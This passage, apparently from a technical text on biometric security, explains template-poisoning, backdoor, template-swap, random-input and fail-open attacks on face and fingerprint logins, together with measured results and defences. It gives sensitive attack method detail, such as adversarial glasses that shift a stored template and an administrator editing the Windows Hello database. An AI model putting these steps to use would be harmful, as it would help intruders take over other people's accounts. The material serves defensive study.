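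Starting from a clean pre-trained network does not prevent the attack if the later training data is poisoned. Chen and colleagues took a face network with 37 clean layers and retrained only the last one on poisoned images. The purple sunglasses then needed 230 images instead of 57 to exceed 90%, but a faint random pattern needed only 11 to reach 99.86%.

Le Roux and colleagues suggest that a company could run two independently trained recognisers and compare their outputs, though they have not tested this on their attack. A trigger planted in one should have no special effect on the other. This defence takes more computing power and requires at least one recogniser to be clean.

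Provenance checks record where data and models came from and confirm, usually with a digital signature, that nobody has altered them since. They would detect that someone had replaced a model in a public collection after its publisher signed it. But a signature shows only who released a file, and a publisher can sign a model that it backdoored itself or trained on somebody else's poisoned data. Provenance checks also would not have stopped Ben, whose pictures came from inside the company.

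## Poisoning one user's stored template

A backdoored face network affects every device that runs it, whereas a template belongs to one user. Many systems keep updating that template for as long as she uses the device. An attacker who influences those updates can target her alone, after the product has shipped and without altering the network.

Suppose the payroll program learns from the faces it accepts, and Ben has a disguise that gets him in as Carla. The program stores his disguised face as a new sample of hers, which pulls her template slightly towards his own face. Next time he can wear a disguise that looks a little more like himself. After enough logins, the program may accept his undisguised face while still accepting Carla's.

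Ben gained Carla's rights with his first successful login. Poisoning her template lets him keep them without a disguise, but gives him no new ones. Lovisotto and colleagues call the result a biometric backdoor and note that an attacker who could get a perfect fake past the sensor at any time would not need one.

### What devices add to a template

An unsupervised system updates the template from samples it has accepted, while a supervised system requires further proof of identity, usually a PIN or passcode, before updating it.

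Face ID does both, according to Apple's *Facial matching security*. After a successful match, it may keep a new embedding of sufficient quality and use it for a limited number of later matches. If a face narrowly fails to match and the user immediately enters the passcode, Face ID captures the face again and adds the result to the enrolled data. It discards this addition once the user stops matching against it, after a limited number of matches, or when someone resets Face ID. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* gives shaving off a full beard as an example of a change that requires the passcode. Apple says Touch ID also expands its map of the fingerprint with use, as it identifies overlapping areas.

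Windows Hello, by contrast, used only supervised updating as of 2019. Microsoft's *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips* says that the "Improve Recognition" option adds another face template, whereas removing the face and scanning it again keeps only the latest scan. A user who suspects tampering with her template should therefore remove it and rescan her face, because adding a template would leave the old ones in place.

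Apple's rule about narrow failures could let someone in without a disguise. Suppose Ana's sister looks like her and knows her passcode. If she narrowly fails the face check on Ana's phone and then enters the passcode, Face ID adds her face to Ana's data. The passcode already gave her more access than Face ID does. But if Ana later changes the passcode, her sister's face might still work for a while, because Apple does not list a new passcode among the events that discard the added data.

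### How far each sample moves the boundary

Suppose each face is a point on a line. Carla's ten enrolled samples are all at 0, and Ben's bare face is at 2. The program accepts any sample within 1 of the average of the stored samples, and it stores every sample it accepts. Ben can adjust his disguise to place his sample anywhere on the line.

A disguised sample at 0 would certainly get in, but it would not move the average. The furthest Ben can go is 1. With that sample in the template, the average of the eleven is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the program now accepts anything up to 1.09. Ben puts his next sample there, which moves the average by another 1/12. After *k* samples, the average is

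1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/(10 + k)

The program accepts Ben's bare face once the average reaches 1. This happens at the 19th sample, which raises the average from 0.998 to 1.03. Each new sample moves the average less because it is a smaller share of the total, so distance protects Carla more than one might expect. If Ben's face were at 3, he would need 68 samples.

When the average reaches 1.03, it is also too far from Carla's face at 0, so the program starts rejecting her. She would probably notice and enrol again, undoing Ben's work. But real attackers may start closer to their victims. If the embeddings of two unrelated people are roughly perpendicular and have length 1, they are about 1.41 apart. Lovisotto and colleagues' threshold for FaceNet was 0.959, so a typical stranger would be about 1.5 times the acceptance distance away. If Ben's face is at 1.5, seven samples bring the average to 0.51,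 and the program accepts both him and Carla. This is only a rough guide, because real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and Ben cannot place his samples exactly.

The number of samples also depends on how the program stores and compares them, and on whether Carla logs in meanwhile.

| How the program compares and stores samples | Samples needed with Ben at 1.5 | Samples needed with Ben at 2 |
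|---|---|---|
| Average of all samples, Carla does not log in | 7 | 19 |
| Average of all samples, Carla logs in after each of Ben's attempts | 15 | He never gets in |
| Average of the ten newest samples, Carla does not log in | 5 | 8 |
| Nearest stored sample | 1 | 1 |

If the program keeps only the ten newest samples, each of Ben's samples replaces one of Carla's, so the average moves faster, and after ten, none of hers are left. If the program compares a face with the nearest stored sample, Ben needs only one intermediate sample. Once the template holds a sample at 1, his bare face at 2 is close enough to be accepted, and the program still accepts Carla because her ten samples remain.

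Carla's own logins help because they pull the average back towards 0. Suppose Ben supplies a share *s* of the new samples. Each of his is a distance of 1 from the average, while each of hers is a distance *c* away on the other side, where *c* is the position of the average. The two pulls balance when

s = (1 − s)c, or c = s/(1 − s)

If Ben supplies half the samples, the average approaches 1 but doesn't reach it. If he supplies one in ten, it stays below about 0.11, which is of little use to him. If his face were at 1.5, he would have to supply about a third of the samples. Carla's logins no longer protect her if Ben has the device to himself for a weekend, and they don't protect her under the nearest-sample rule, because they don't affect the sample at 1.

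Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derived bounds on poisoning for detectors that flag data too far from a running average. They found that an unconstrained attacker can poison such a detector effectively, but that external constraints, such as a limit on the attacker's share of the traffic, can put a strict upper bound on the attacker's gain.

### Tests on face recognisers

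Biggio and colleagues had earlier shown that an attacker could gradually move a face template towards his own face. Lovisotto and colleagues say that in the first version of this attack, the attacker knew the victim's stored template. In a later version he had only a photograph, but it was the one in the test set closest to the centre of the victim's template. That system compared faces using eigenfaces, enrolled five samples per user and discarded old ones, so the attack displaced the owner. The owner's false reject rate (FRR) rose above 40% after five injected samples and above 90% after ten.

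Lovisotto and colleagues wanted an attack that the victim would not notice. Their attacker has one photograph of the victim that the system would accept but that is not part of the template. He can present his face to the camera, but cannot feed image files into the system or edit the template. He knows the network and the type of matching rule. He disguises himself with coloured glasses frames, an idea from earlier work in which printed frames fooled face recognisers.

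If *x* is a picture of the attacker, *y* the photograph of the victim and *g* the colours of the frames, the attacker wants to make

‖f(x + g) − f(y)‖

smaller. He starts with frames that leave his embedding where it was, then changes the colours step by step so that it moves towards the victim's. He keeps the intermediate designs, because each would land at a different point between the two faces. The search also favours smooth patterns and colours that a printer can reproduce, and it optimises one pair of frames over many pictures of the attacker so that a small change of pose does not spoil the effect.

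The attacker has to choose a frame design for each injection. The matcher rejects frames that leave him looking too much like himself, but frames that make him look too much like the victim hardly change the template. He cannot see the boundary between what the matcher accepts and rejects, so he practises on other people whose templates he knows and notes which designs it accepts. After he had practised on ten pairs of attacker and victim, the system accepted 79% to 83% of the samples he chose this way, depending on the network.

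The full test used 1,000 attacker-victim pairs, three networks (FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50) and three matching rules. The rules were the average, the nearest sample and a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the owner's samples. Each victim had ten enrolled samples, as in the example on the line, and the system discarded nothing. An attack counted as successful once the system accepted more than half of the attacker's pictures without glasses. The table gives the share of successful attacks on FaceNet after one, three and ten attempts, counting attempts that the system refused.

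| Matching rule | Weight of samples | One | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Equal | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| Average | Recent ones count more | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| Nearest sample | Equal | 40% | 93% | 95% |
| Nearest sample | Recent ones count more | 86% | 97% | 97% |
| Learned boundary | Equal | 6% | 35% | 81% |
| Learned boundary | Recent ones count more | 10% | 49% | 73% |

The results with equal weights roughly match those on the line, where an attacker at 1.5 needed seven samples under the average rule and one under the nearest-sample rule. Giving more weight to recent samples sped up the attack under the average rule, because the attacker's samples are the recent ones. The other two networks were no safer. With equal weights and the average rule, ten attempts were enough to succeed against 85% of victims on VGG16 and 97% on ResNet-50.

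The owner would have noticed little, because the FRR and the false accept rate (FAR) for other strangers barely changed during the attack, except for a small rise in FAR with the learned boundary. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the difference from Biggio and colleagues' results mainly to the larger number of enrolled samples and to keeping old ones.

The attack was much weaker against networks the attacker did not know. Glasses designed on one network and presented to another succeeded in around 15% of cases after ten attempts, with rates from 5% to 30% depending on the networks and the matching rule. Different training data made a large difference even when the architecture was the same. Glasses designed on one version of FaceNet succeeded 22% to 27% of the time on the other, but only 9% to 14% in the opposite direction. Most attacks failed because the attacker never found a design that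 the target accepted. He also practised choosing designs on the target system in these tests, so an attacker who could not do that might do worse.

Several features of the experiment favoured the attacker. Lovisotto and colleagues edited the glasses onto photographs, where they covered about 9% of the image, so the results don't account for printing errors, changing light or any liveness check. They acknowledge that poisoning requires more precise control than impersonation, because the result depends on exactly where each sample lands. The attacker also needs new glasses for each injection. In the experiment, the attacker's samples were added to the template one after another, with no logins by the owner in between.

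The thresholds were also lenient, because the system ran at its equal error rate (EER). A stricter threshold makes disguised samples harder to get accepted and shortens each step. At a threshold of 0.7, two perpendicular faces would be about twice the acceptance distance apart instead of 1.5 times. On the line, the average rule would then require 19 samples instead of seven, and it would reject the owner by the time it accepted the attacker. Face ID also differs from the experiment because it discards added samples after a limited number of matches, although Apple does not publish the limit. The 77% from 2019 is therefore good evidence that the mechanism works on deep networks, but a poor estimate of the risk to a current phone.

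### Refusing or undoing bad updates

A system could require a closer match for an update than for a login. In the line example, suppose the program still accepts logins within a distance of 1 from the average but stores only samples within 0.5. Each of Ben's samples then moves the average half as far. With his face at 1.5, he needs 19 samples instead of seven. But the system also stops learning from samples that differ a lot from the template, such as Carla's face after she changes her hair and glasses.

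Biggio and colleagues proposed drawing a sphere around the current template. If several updates in a row quickly push the average outside the sphere, the system discards them and restores the previous average. Lovisotto and colleagues object that ordinary changes can also push the average outside. When someone grows a beard, for example, his new samples cluster away from the old ones in the embedding space, and the system would discard the updates he needs.

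Kloft and Laskov's approach includes monitoring the error rate. In a face system, this would mean checking whether the system had started to reject the owner's genuine samples. That requires a separate test set of her samples, which a phone usually doesn't have. This check would also have missed the glasses attack, because the owner's false rejection rate barely changed.

Lovisotto and colleagues instead look at the direction of the updates. All the attacker's samples lie on his side of the template, while the owner's should scatter more. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between the average and two consecutive samples, the system calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

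cos θ = (Δ₁ · Δ₂) / (‖Δ₁‖ ‖Δ₂‖)

In a two-dimensional example with the average at (0, 0), two of Carla's samples, at (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.4, 0.3), are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Two of Ben's, at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), point in nearly the same direction and have a cosine of 0.96. The system treats a high cosine as a sign of poisoning and removes the samples.

They tested the detector on more than 1.1 million legitimate updates, grouped to make detection hard. One group, for example, had pictures of a person within a three-year age span, and others had only pictures with facial hair, with glasses or with the head turned. The detector's equal error rate (EER), where the share of malicious updates it misses equals the share of legitimate ones it wrongly flags, was mostly around 7%, but rose to about 14% for people wearing glasses or sunglasses. Sunglasses shift the embedding in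 a consistent direction, much as the attacker's glasses do.

A false alarm does the owner little harm, because she still gets in and the system just doesn't learn from that login. Set at its equal error rate (EER), the detector caught over 99% of attacks by the second injection attempt. By then, the system accepted the attacker's bare face less than 6% of the time.

Those figures are for the average rule with equal weights, although Lovisotto and colleagues say the other rules gave similar results. The detector can still miss attacks on the nearest-sample rule, because it needs two updates to compare and one injection is often enough. With equal weights, a single attempt succeeded against 38% to 61% of victims, depending on the network. The attacker's next login, without glasses, could supply the second update and trigger the detector, but by then he would already have access. He might also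 wait for the owner to log in between his injections, so that no two of his samples were consecutive. The test used unbroken runs of his samples, so it doesn't show how well the detector would handle interrupted ones.

Supervised updating removes the need to guess whose sample it is. If the system requires the PIN before every update, Ben's glasses may get him in as Carla but won't change her template. The protection is only as strong as the PIN, so it fails against relatives or colleagues who know it. Users also have to type a PIN on a device they chose partly to avoid typing one, which is why Lovisotto and colleagues consider unsupervised updating better for usability.

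### Replacing the template directly

A PIN or a detector that monitors new samples doesn't help if the attacker can write to the system's template storage. *Windows Hello for Business* (2025), a blog series by the security company ERNW, showed that a local administrator could write to this storage on PCs without Enhanced Sign-in Security, the hardened mode of Windows Hello. The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) funded the work.

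Windows Hello for Business signs employees in to their company's network with a cryptographic key that a face match unlocks. The face only affects whether Windows allows the key to be used and for whom; it isn't used to create the key.

Windows keeps the templates in an encrypted database, where each record links a template to a user account. A checksum in an encrypted header shows whether someone has altered the contents. But the biometric service has to open the database without anyone entering a password, so everything needed to decrypt it is on the PC. ERNW found that an administrator could therefore read the database, alter it and insert a matching checksum.

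In ERNW's demonstration, a local administrator and a network user had enrolled their faces on the same PC. The researchers swapped the account identities attached to the two templates. Each user's face then opened the other's account.

A later post in ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business* series describes a version of the attack that no longer requires the attacker to enrol on the victim's PC. He enrols on any machine, extracts his template and puts it into the victim's record on the target PC, where he has administrator rights. He can then use his own face to log in to the company's network as the victim. ERNW presented the attack at Black Hat in August 2025, and Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business* reported that it could admit any face or fingerprint.

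Suppose Ben administers a PC on which Carla has enrolled. His rights cover that machine, but not the payroll records on the company's network. By planting his template, he gains her rights on the network. The recogniser correctly matches Ben's face to the stored template, so improving its accuracy or tightening its threshold would not stop him.

For drift, Ben needs repeated access to the camera and a convincing disguise, but no special rights on the computer. For replacement, he needs administrator rights, but no disguise or knowledge of how the network works. Carla may notice replacement more easily, because her face no longer unlocks her account if Ben overwrites her only template, and it opens the wrong account if he swaps templates.

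Protecting the encryption key better would not solve the problem. Many PCs have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that protects keys, but ERNW's researchers said that even with a TPM, Windows would have to retrieve the templates without a secret from the user, so an administrator could make the same request. A PIN is different because the user supplies it at each login, and Windows uses it in unlocking the key. Deriving a secret from the face would achieve something similar, but it would require a massive redesign.

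Enhanced Sign-in Security instead uses virtualization to prevent administrators from accessing the face algorithm. Microsoft describes this as isolating the algorithm from the rest of Windows. ERNW reported the attack to Microsoft but expected no separate fix, because this option already existed and the attack had several prerequisites.

The BSI published the full results in a 170-page document in July 2026, according to ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business full report has been released* (2026). This confirms that the BSI stands behind the findings, but it is not an independent replication, because ERNW did the work. Biometric Update's *BSI analysis exposes limits of Windows Hello biometrics* notes that the researchers examined a 2021 edition of Windows 10, so details may differ on newer versions.

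The same analysis found that a template can be unsafe from enrolment. The researchers enrolled a mask in place of a real face, then logged in with another mask of the same person. In another experiment, someone enrolled wearing a scarf, glasses and a hood, and a different person wearing the same things could log in. When the first person enrolled again with an uncovered face, the researchers could no longer reproduce the error. A poor enrolment can therefore create a template that accepts an attacker, who would otherwise have to make the template drift gradually. Checking the quality of the first samples would help prevent this.

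According to ap Verlag's *Projekt »Windows seziert«*, the BSI recommends turning on Enhanced Sign-in Security, which requires compatible sensors, and enrolling only one person per device. It also recommends disk encryption and a TPM that limits repeated guesses. Enrolling one person per device prevents an attacker from swapping two users' templates, but not from planting a template made elsewhere. To prevent that, a company without compatible sensors has to control who gets administrator rights.

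Microsoft's latest changes may limit what a planted face can do. *Expand passwordless access with confidence* (November 2026) announced that users will sign in with their PIN first after a restart and can use face or fingerprint for later unlocks. As described, this would stop Ben's face from opening Carla's account just after a restart, but his face might still work once she had entered her PIN and walked away. New event logs will also record whether someone unlocked the device with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. A company could use them to spot a face login while Carla was elsewhere, but an entry listing only "face" would not show that it was Ben's.

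## Errors that grant access

When Ben plants his own template in Carla's record, the recogniser admits him even though it is working correctly. He may not need to plant anything if the system makes a mistake he can exploit. "Error" can mean three things in a learned authenticator, and Ben can cause some of them much more easily than others.

| Error | What goes wrong | Can an attacker cause it at will? |
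|---|---|---|
| False acceptance within the measured rate | Two people's samples happen to be close together | No, but he can choose a victim he resembles or try many different samples |
| Confident answer on unfamiliar input | The model accepts data unlike anything in its training | Often, if he can submit any data he likes |
| Software fault | The program around the model mishandles a failure | Usually, once he knows what triggers it |

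### False acceptance is not equal for everyone

A system with a false acceptance rate (FAR) of one in 100,000 is working as designed when it accepts one stranger in 100,000. A stranger can't choose to be the one accepted, and presenting the same face again will usually give the same result.

The false acceptance rate (FAR) is an average, so an attacker can improve his odds by choosing whom to attack. Apple, for example, warns that false matches are more likely between twins and siblings. Rates can also differ between whole groups. A FAR of one in 100,000 could be the average of one in a million for 90% of comparisons and about one in 11,000 for the other 10%. If that 10% were comparisons within one age group or ethnic group, its members would be 91 times as likely as other people to get into one another's accounts, and the published figure would not show this.

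The faces of white men over 60 varied less, which made them easier to cover with master faces. This suggests that false match rates differ between groups, but it does not show how often two ordinary men in that group match each other. Vendors would have to publish separate rates for each group to show that.

### Confident answers on unfamiliar input

The systems in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* used a classifier trained for each user to separate her samples from other people's, rather than measuring the distance to a template. Such a classifier must assign every possible input either to the user or to other people, even if the input resembles nobody's samples.

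Suppose each sample is a single number between 0 and 1. All of Carla's samples are below 0.5 and everybody else's are above it. A boundary at 0.5 makes no mistakes on real people, so its FAR is zero, but it accepts half of all random numbers.

In the worst case, a face system with an equal error rate (EER) of 3% accepted 78% of random lists of numbers, so an attacker would need fewer than two attempts on average. One classifier with an EER of 5% accepted 12% of 100,000 images of coloured noise that FaceNet had turned into embeddings. The noise embeddings all fell within a tiny region, far from those of nearly every user, where the classifier had no training examples.

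For several classifiers, a stricter threshold hardly reduced the share of random inputs they accepted, because they gave those inputs confidence scores as high as the ones they gave the user's own.

The risk also varied between users. One voice classifier accepted random numbers 55% of the time for one person, compared with an average of about 1% across users. Inconsistency in a user's own samples may explain the difference. In simulated data, when one user's samples varied more than other people's, her error rates on real samples rose only slightly, but her classifier came to accept almost the whole space of possible inputs. Someone whose voice or gait is inconsistent may therefore have a much weaker login than the test results suggest.

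Training on artificial noise, the remedy for random numbers, did little to stop the noise images. The researchers had to add noise images to the training data as well, which reduced the acceptance rate for such images to 3% or less. A matcher that measured similarity to a template accepted almost no random input on simulated data, but had a higher EER. The phone matchers described at the start are closer to this design, so the 78% should not be taken as an estimate for them.

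### Failing open and failing closed

*Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication* (2020) lists eight points where someone can attack a biometric system, including feature extraction, the matcher and the final decision. A programming mistake at any of these points can have the same effect as tampering, and the attacker then only has to trigger the mistake.

A program that fails open grants access when something goes wrong, while one that fails closed refuses it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder recommended fail-safe defaults, meaning that a program should deny access unless it finds a reason to permit it. They credited E. Glaser with suggesting the idea in 1965. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the passage in *Principles*, written for a university course.

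Saltzer and Schroeder argue that people are more likely to notice mistakes that deny access than mistakes that grant it. If a program denies access by default, a mistake tends to keep out someone who should get in, and that person complains. A mistake in a program that allows access by default tends to let in someone who should stay out. People may not notice this mistake, because ordinary users don't try to access what they aren't allowed to.

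MITRE's *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely", covers more than failing open in the strict sense. It includes any design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than necessary, such as a weaker encryption method. MITRE says the usual motive is to "fail functional", which means keeping the product running to save on administration and support. Its example is a network switch that normally sends each message only to the intended machine. When its address table overflows, which an attacker can cause, the switch may start sending messages to every machine.

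In 2025 OWASP added a category called Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions to its list of web-application risks. According to Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025), it covers programs that fail to prevent an unusual situation, fail to recognise it or respond badly to it. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses in the category, including failing open, dividing by zero and ignoring a function's return value. Either of the last two could cause a face login to grant access wrongly.

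### A distance that is not a number

Suppose the payroll program scales every embedding to length 1 by dividing it by its own length. Ben covers the camera, and the network happens to produce a list of zeros. The program then divides zero by zero. Standard computer arithmetic returns a special value called "not a number" instead of stopping, and any distance calculated from that value is also "not a number".

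The program then compares this value with the threshold. A comparison such as "is it below 1?" or "is it above 1?" is false whenever one side is not a number, so two ways of writing the login test give opposite results.

| Distance | Accept if below 1, otherwise reject | Reject if above 1, otherwise accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Accept | Accept |
| 1.3 | Reject | Reject |
| Not a number | Reject | Accept |

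The two versions make the same decision for every face that produces a valid distance other than exactly 1, so a test with a million photographs could give them identical error rates. The version that grants access unless a condition for refusal is met fails open, as Saltzer and Schroeder's argument predicts, and would admit Ben to any account.

The bad value can also reach the template. If the program averages Carla's ten enrolled samples and one of them contains "not a number", the average does too, and every later distance is also "not a number". The safer version then locks Carla out until she enrols again, while the other version admits everyone to her account. The program should therefore check that an embedding contains only ordinary numbers before storing or comparing it, and record an error if it doesn't.

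### A missing face that matches itself

Now suppose the face detector returns a list of zeros when it finds no face, and the program doesn't scale it. Carla enrols in a dark room. The detector fails, and the program stores the zeros as her template. Later Ben covers the camera and claims to be Carla. The detector fails again and returns the same zeros, so the distance is

‖0 − 0‖ = 0

A distance of zero is the best possible match. Granting access only when the distance is below the threshold does not help, because zero is below any positive threshold. The mistake is that the detector returns the same kind of output when it fails as when it finds a face.

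Whether the program accepts people who show their faces depends on the threshold. FaceNet's embeddings have length 1, so each is at a distance of exactly 1 from a list of zeros. With the threshold of 0.959 that Lovisotto and colleagues used, the program would accept anyone who hides their face and reject everyone who shows it, including Carla, who would soon complain. Schroff and colleagues' example used a threshold of 1.1 on the squared distance, which is also 1 here. With that threshold, the program would accept every face, so Carla would notice nothing wrong.

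Ben needs a victim whose enrolment failed. In a one-to-many search, he doesn't need to know who that is, because a single bad template among 10,000 will match the image from his covered camera.

The detector should instead return a separate "no face" result, and the program must check for it at both enrolment and login before continuing. The program could also treat a distance of exactly zero as suspicious, since genuine captures always differ a little.

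Both examples are invented, but real products have had related problems. *BrutePrint* (Chen and He, 2023) describes a flaw in Samsung phones, CVE-2019-17668, in which the texture of some screen protectors interfered with fingerprint matching. A stranger's finger could then match without any attempt at deception. Fingerprint software normally subtracts fixed patterns, including those of a screen protector, before matching. According to the paper, the flaw could be exploited by accident when the texture triggered an update of the template. Presumably the update added the pattern to the template, and any finger pressed on the same protector would share that pattern. The paper lists the flaw among those that vendors had patched.

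The BSI's experiment with the scarf, glasses and hood is similar. In each case, both the template and the sample included something other than the user's body.

### Services that do not answer

A login may depend on other programs. The payroll program might send each picture to a liveness service and request a risk score from another service, waiting two seconds for each. If the liveness service doesn't answer in time, the program has no evidence of whether the face is live or fake. A programmer who wants to keep the login working could treat a missing answer as a pass. Ben could then hold up a photograph of Carla while flooding the liveness service with requests to delay its answer. If the check runs through his own phone, he could block the connection instead.

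A missing risk score can cause the same problem less visibly. If the program sets the score to 0 before fetching the real one, and 0 means "no risk", a timeout looks like a safe login. GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, which lists vulnerabilities under MITRE's entry, includes a comparable case from June 2026. The program OpenClaw could "fall open" when handling Mattermost chats if the channel type was missing. OpenClaw is not a biometric product, but one could easily have the same flaw of treating a missing value as permission.

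The liveness model might also fail to load when the program starts. If the program carries on anyway, MITRE lists this as a specific form of failing open. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted access checks to apply during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. A team that tests a login only while every service is running will miss all these faults.

GCVE lists 129 vulnerabilities under the entry, though some are duplicates, including the OpenClaw record. The total is probably a poor guide to how common the problem is. MITRE noted in 2008 that companies rarely report design flaws publicly because such flaws are hard to fix.

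### Falling back to a weaker method

Many systems offer another way to authenticate when a biometric check fails. *Snooping on Snoopers* (2022) notes that biometric methods on phones all fall back on a secret, such as a PIN. The user still has to prove who she is, so this isn't failing open. But if an attacker can make the stronger method fail, he can choose the weaker one.

In *Please enter your PIN*, Tiefenau, Häring and colleagues (2019) describe how an attacker could learn a phone's PIN by blocking fingerprint unlocking. He picks up the victim's unattended phone and presses his own finger on the sensor until the phone stops accepting fingerprints, which took five failures on the iPhones they describe. Restarting the phone has the same effect. When the victim comes back, she has to type her PIN, and he watches her do it. He then waits for another chance to take the phone. In their experiments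 on an iPhone 5s, lip balm or a few drops of water on the sensor also stopped it from working.

An attacker who uses the passcode doesn't need to fool the recogniser, and on an iPhone the passcode permits more than a face or fingerprint does.

Tiefenau and colleagues surveyed 200 people in the United States, half with iPhones and half with Android phones. Of the 145 who used a fingerprint or face, 67% did not always know why their phone had required a PIN instead, and 55% said they had chosen an easy PIN because they seldom needed it. About two thirds of all participants left their phones unattended at least occasionally. These results make the attack plausible, but the researchers did not try it on the participants, and people who don't know why their phone requires a PIN may still notice someone looking over their shoulder.

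The same paper suggests that the lock screen show the reason, such as five failed fingerprints in the last five minutes, and the time of the last unlock. It also suggests PIN methods that are harder to observe. Designers had rejected many of these as too slow for everyday use, but speed matters less for a method that people use only occasionally.

A web service can fall back to a weaker login method without telling the account owner. If its face check times out and it emails a code instead, an attacker needs only access to the owner's mailbox. The service could at least tell the owner which method the login used and, after a login by emailed code, refuse operations that normally require the face check.

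### Failed attempts that the phone did not count

Chen and He documented an error-handling flaw that turned rare false acceptances into a practical attack. Phones usually take several images during one fingerprint attempt and accept if any matches. If the sensor data arrives damaged, the phone cancels the attempt without counting it as a failure, since a hardware fault isn't the user's mistake.

The phone could compare several wrong fingerprints with the template, then receive damaged data and cancel the whole attempt. Together, these behaviors let an attacker who could damage the data on purpose make guesses that didn't count as failed attempts. If one of the guesses matched, the phone unlocked before the error occurred.

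Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false match, as extra templates do in a one-to-many search. With one finger enrolled and a FAR of one in 50,000, an impostor has a 0.01% chance of getting in within five tries. Within 50,000 tries the chance is 63%, or over 99% if five fingers are enrolled.

Chen and He tested ten phones running Android 8 to 11, HarmonyOS 2 or iOS 14. Cancelling attempts removed the limit on all six Android phones. The two iPhones allowed 15 attempts instead of five, apparently because they also tracked cancellations. During a lockout, four phones, including the two running HarmonyOS, refused to open but still compared fingerprints with the template, and their behaviour revealed whether one had matched. The attacker could submit that fingerprint again after the lockout.

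To submit fingerprints from a database, the attacker had to open the phone and attach a circuit board costing about $15 between the sensor and the processor. This worked on every phone except the iPhones, which encrypt that connection. On one Android phone, Chen and He submitted images from a different type of sensor. The phone rejected all of them, probably at the liveness check. After a neural network converted the images to the style of the phone's own sensor, none triggered that rejection, and the phone accepted 71% of those that showed an enrolled finger.

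They estimated that a full attack on the six Android phones would take 2.9 to 13.9 hours on average with one finger enrolled, and 40 minutes to 2.8 hours with the maximum number. They calculated these times from the expected number of guesses and the measured speed of each attempt, not from completed attacks on strangers' phones. The estimates also leave out the 29% of enrolled fingerprints that conversion spoiled in the earlier test. Even so, an attacker would have plenty of time, because most Android phones required the passcode only after 72 hours without an unlock.

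Chen and He propose counting cancelled attempts too. After a certain number, the phone would unlock only if the whole attempt finished without a cancellation. A genuine hardware fault would then delay the user briefly but wouldn't lock her out. They also recommend encrypting the connection to the sensor and making the phone behave identically whether or not a finger matches. They suspect that face and iris systems could have the same flaw, because Android's shared code for other biometrics contains the same kind of cancellation, but they did not test any.

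The counter had another fault. Each phone kept one count of failed fingerprints per user, and unlocking the screen reset that count for every app. Someone who knew the screen passcode could therefore keep guessing fingerprints in an app by unlocking the screen whenever they neared the limit. On nine of the ten phones, this defeated the limit in at least one of the built-in payment and privacy apps tested. The person could already open the phone, and the fault gave them a way to gain the separate right to make payments.

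### The cost of refusing

If the liveness service fails to answer one request in a thousand, a company that fails closed and has 10,000 logins a day will turn away ten rightful users a day. An attacker who can overload the service can keep out the entire staff, instead of locking one account at a time by deliberately failing to log in. Saltzer and Schroeder observed in 1975 that skilled users of most systems knew at least one way to crash them and so deny access to everyone else.

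Failing closed is usually the better choice for a login, because the company learns about the problem at once and can help the people it has turned away. But if a hospital's staff can't open patient records during an outage, the delay may do more harm than an intruder would. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which lets people out but not in and has an alarm to discourage unnecessary use. A hospital could similarly give staff an emergency login that requires a different proof of identity and alerts a supervisor.

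Designers also soften lockouts with delays. Several of the phones that Chen and He tested allowed four or ten rounds of five attempts, with a 30-second wait between rounds, before they required the passcode. With a FAR of one in 50,000 and one finger enrolled, a stranger would have only a 0.1% chance of unlocking the phone in 50 attempts. A child playing with the phone would be less likely to lock its owner out, but an attacker could still make the phone require the passcode by using up the attempts over a few minutes.

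MITRE recommends dividing a product into parts so that the failure of one does not affect the rest. For the payroll program, this could mean running a second liveness service on separate equipment, so that an attacker would have to overload both. The program could also stop and refer the decision to a person. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) calls this "fail-and-report" and cites a system for AI agents that let 79.5% of actions proceed, blocked 14.4% and referred 6.1% to a human. A help desk could take the referred face logins, but it would need a reliable way to identify callers. Otherwise, Ben could cause a timeout and then phone the help desk pretending to be Carla.

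## Models that decide what a user may do

A face matcher that mistakes Ben for Carla gives him an administrator's rights indirectly, because the payroll program still has to look up what Carla may do. Other models help make that later decision by setting how much proof a user must give, or which files and functions the user may open. If such a model wrongly lets Ben create accounts, the error is itself vertical escalation, because he gains an administrator's right under his own name.

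### How much proof to demand

Risk-based authentication requires more proof of identity when a login looks unusual. *Resilient Risk based Adaptive Authentication and Authorization (RAD-AA) Framework* (Singh, Patel and Chaudhary, 2022) proposes a design in which a trained model rates each request as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on the location, the device, the reputation of the network address and "impossible travel", which means two logins from places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in the time available. A username and password may be enough at low risk, while at high risk the user might also have to approve a notification on a phone or answer security questions.

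In this design, the server that issues a user's rights can also use the score to grant fewer rights, or none, when a request is high-risk. Singh and colleagues specify that the score never overrides the other checks, so a mistakenly low score should not give Ben anything those checks would have refused. But they also write that the system can "upgrade" rights based on the score. If Ben can get extra rights by looking safe, an error in the score is enough to elevate his privileges.

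A score that can only tighten security can still let an attacker in if the company relies on it and the score is wrong. If the payroll program skips the phone code for low-risk logins, someone who has Carla's password can log in whenever the score is wrongly low.

### Scoring a login

One way to calculate the risk is with likelihood ratios. For each feature *x* of a login, such as its region, the service divides the feature's share of all users' logins by its share of Carla's:

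p(x) / p(x | Carla)

The service rarely has enough confirmed attacks to compare Carla's logins with attackers' logins, so it compares them with everyone's logins instead. A region that is common in general but rare for Carla raises the risk. A browser version that is as rare for her as for everyone else has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the risk.

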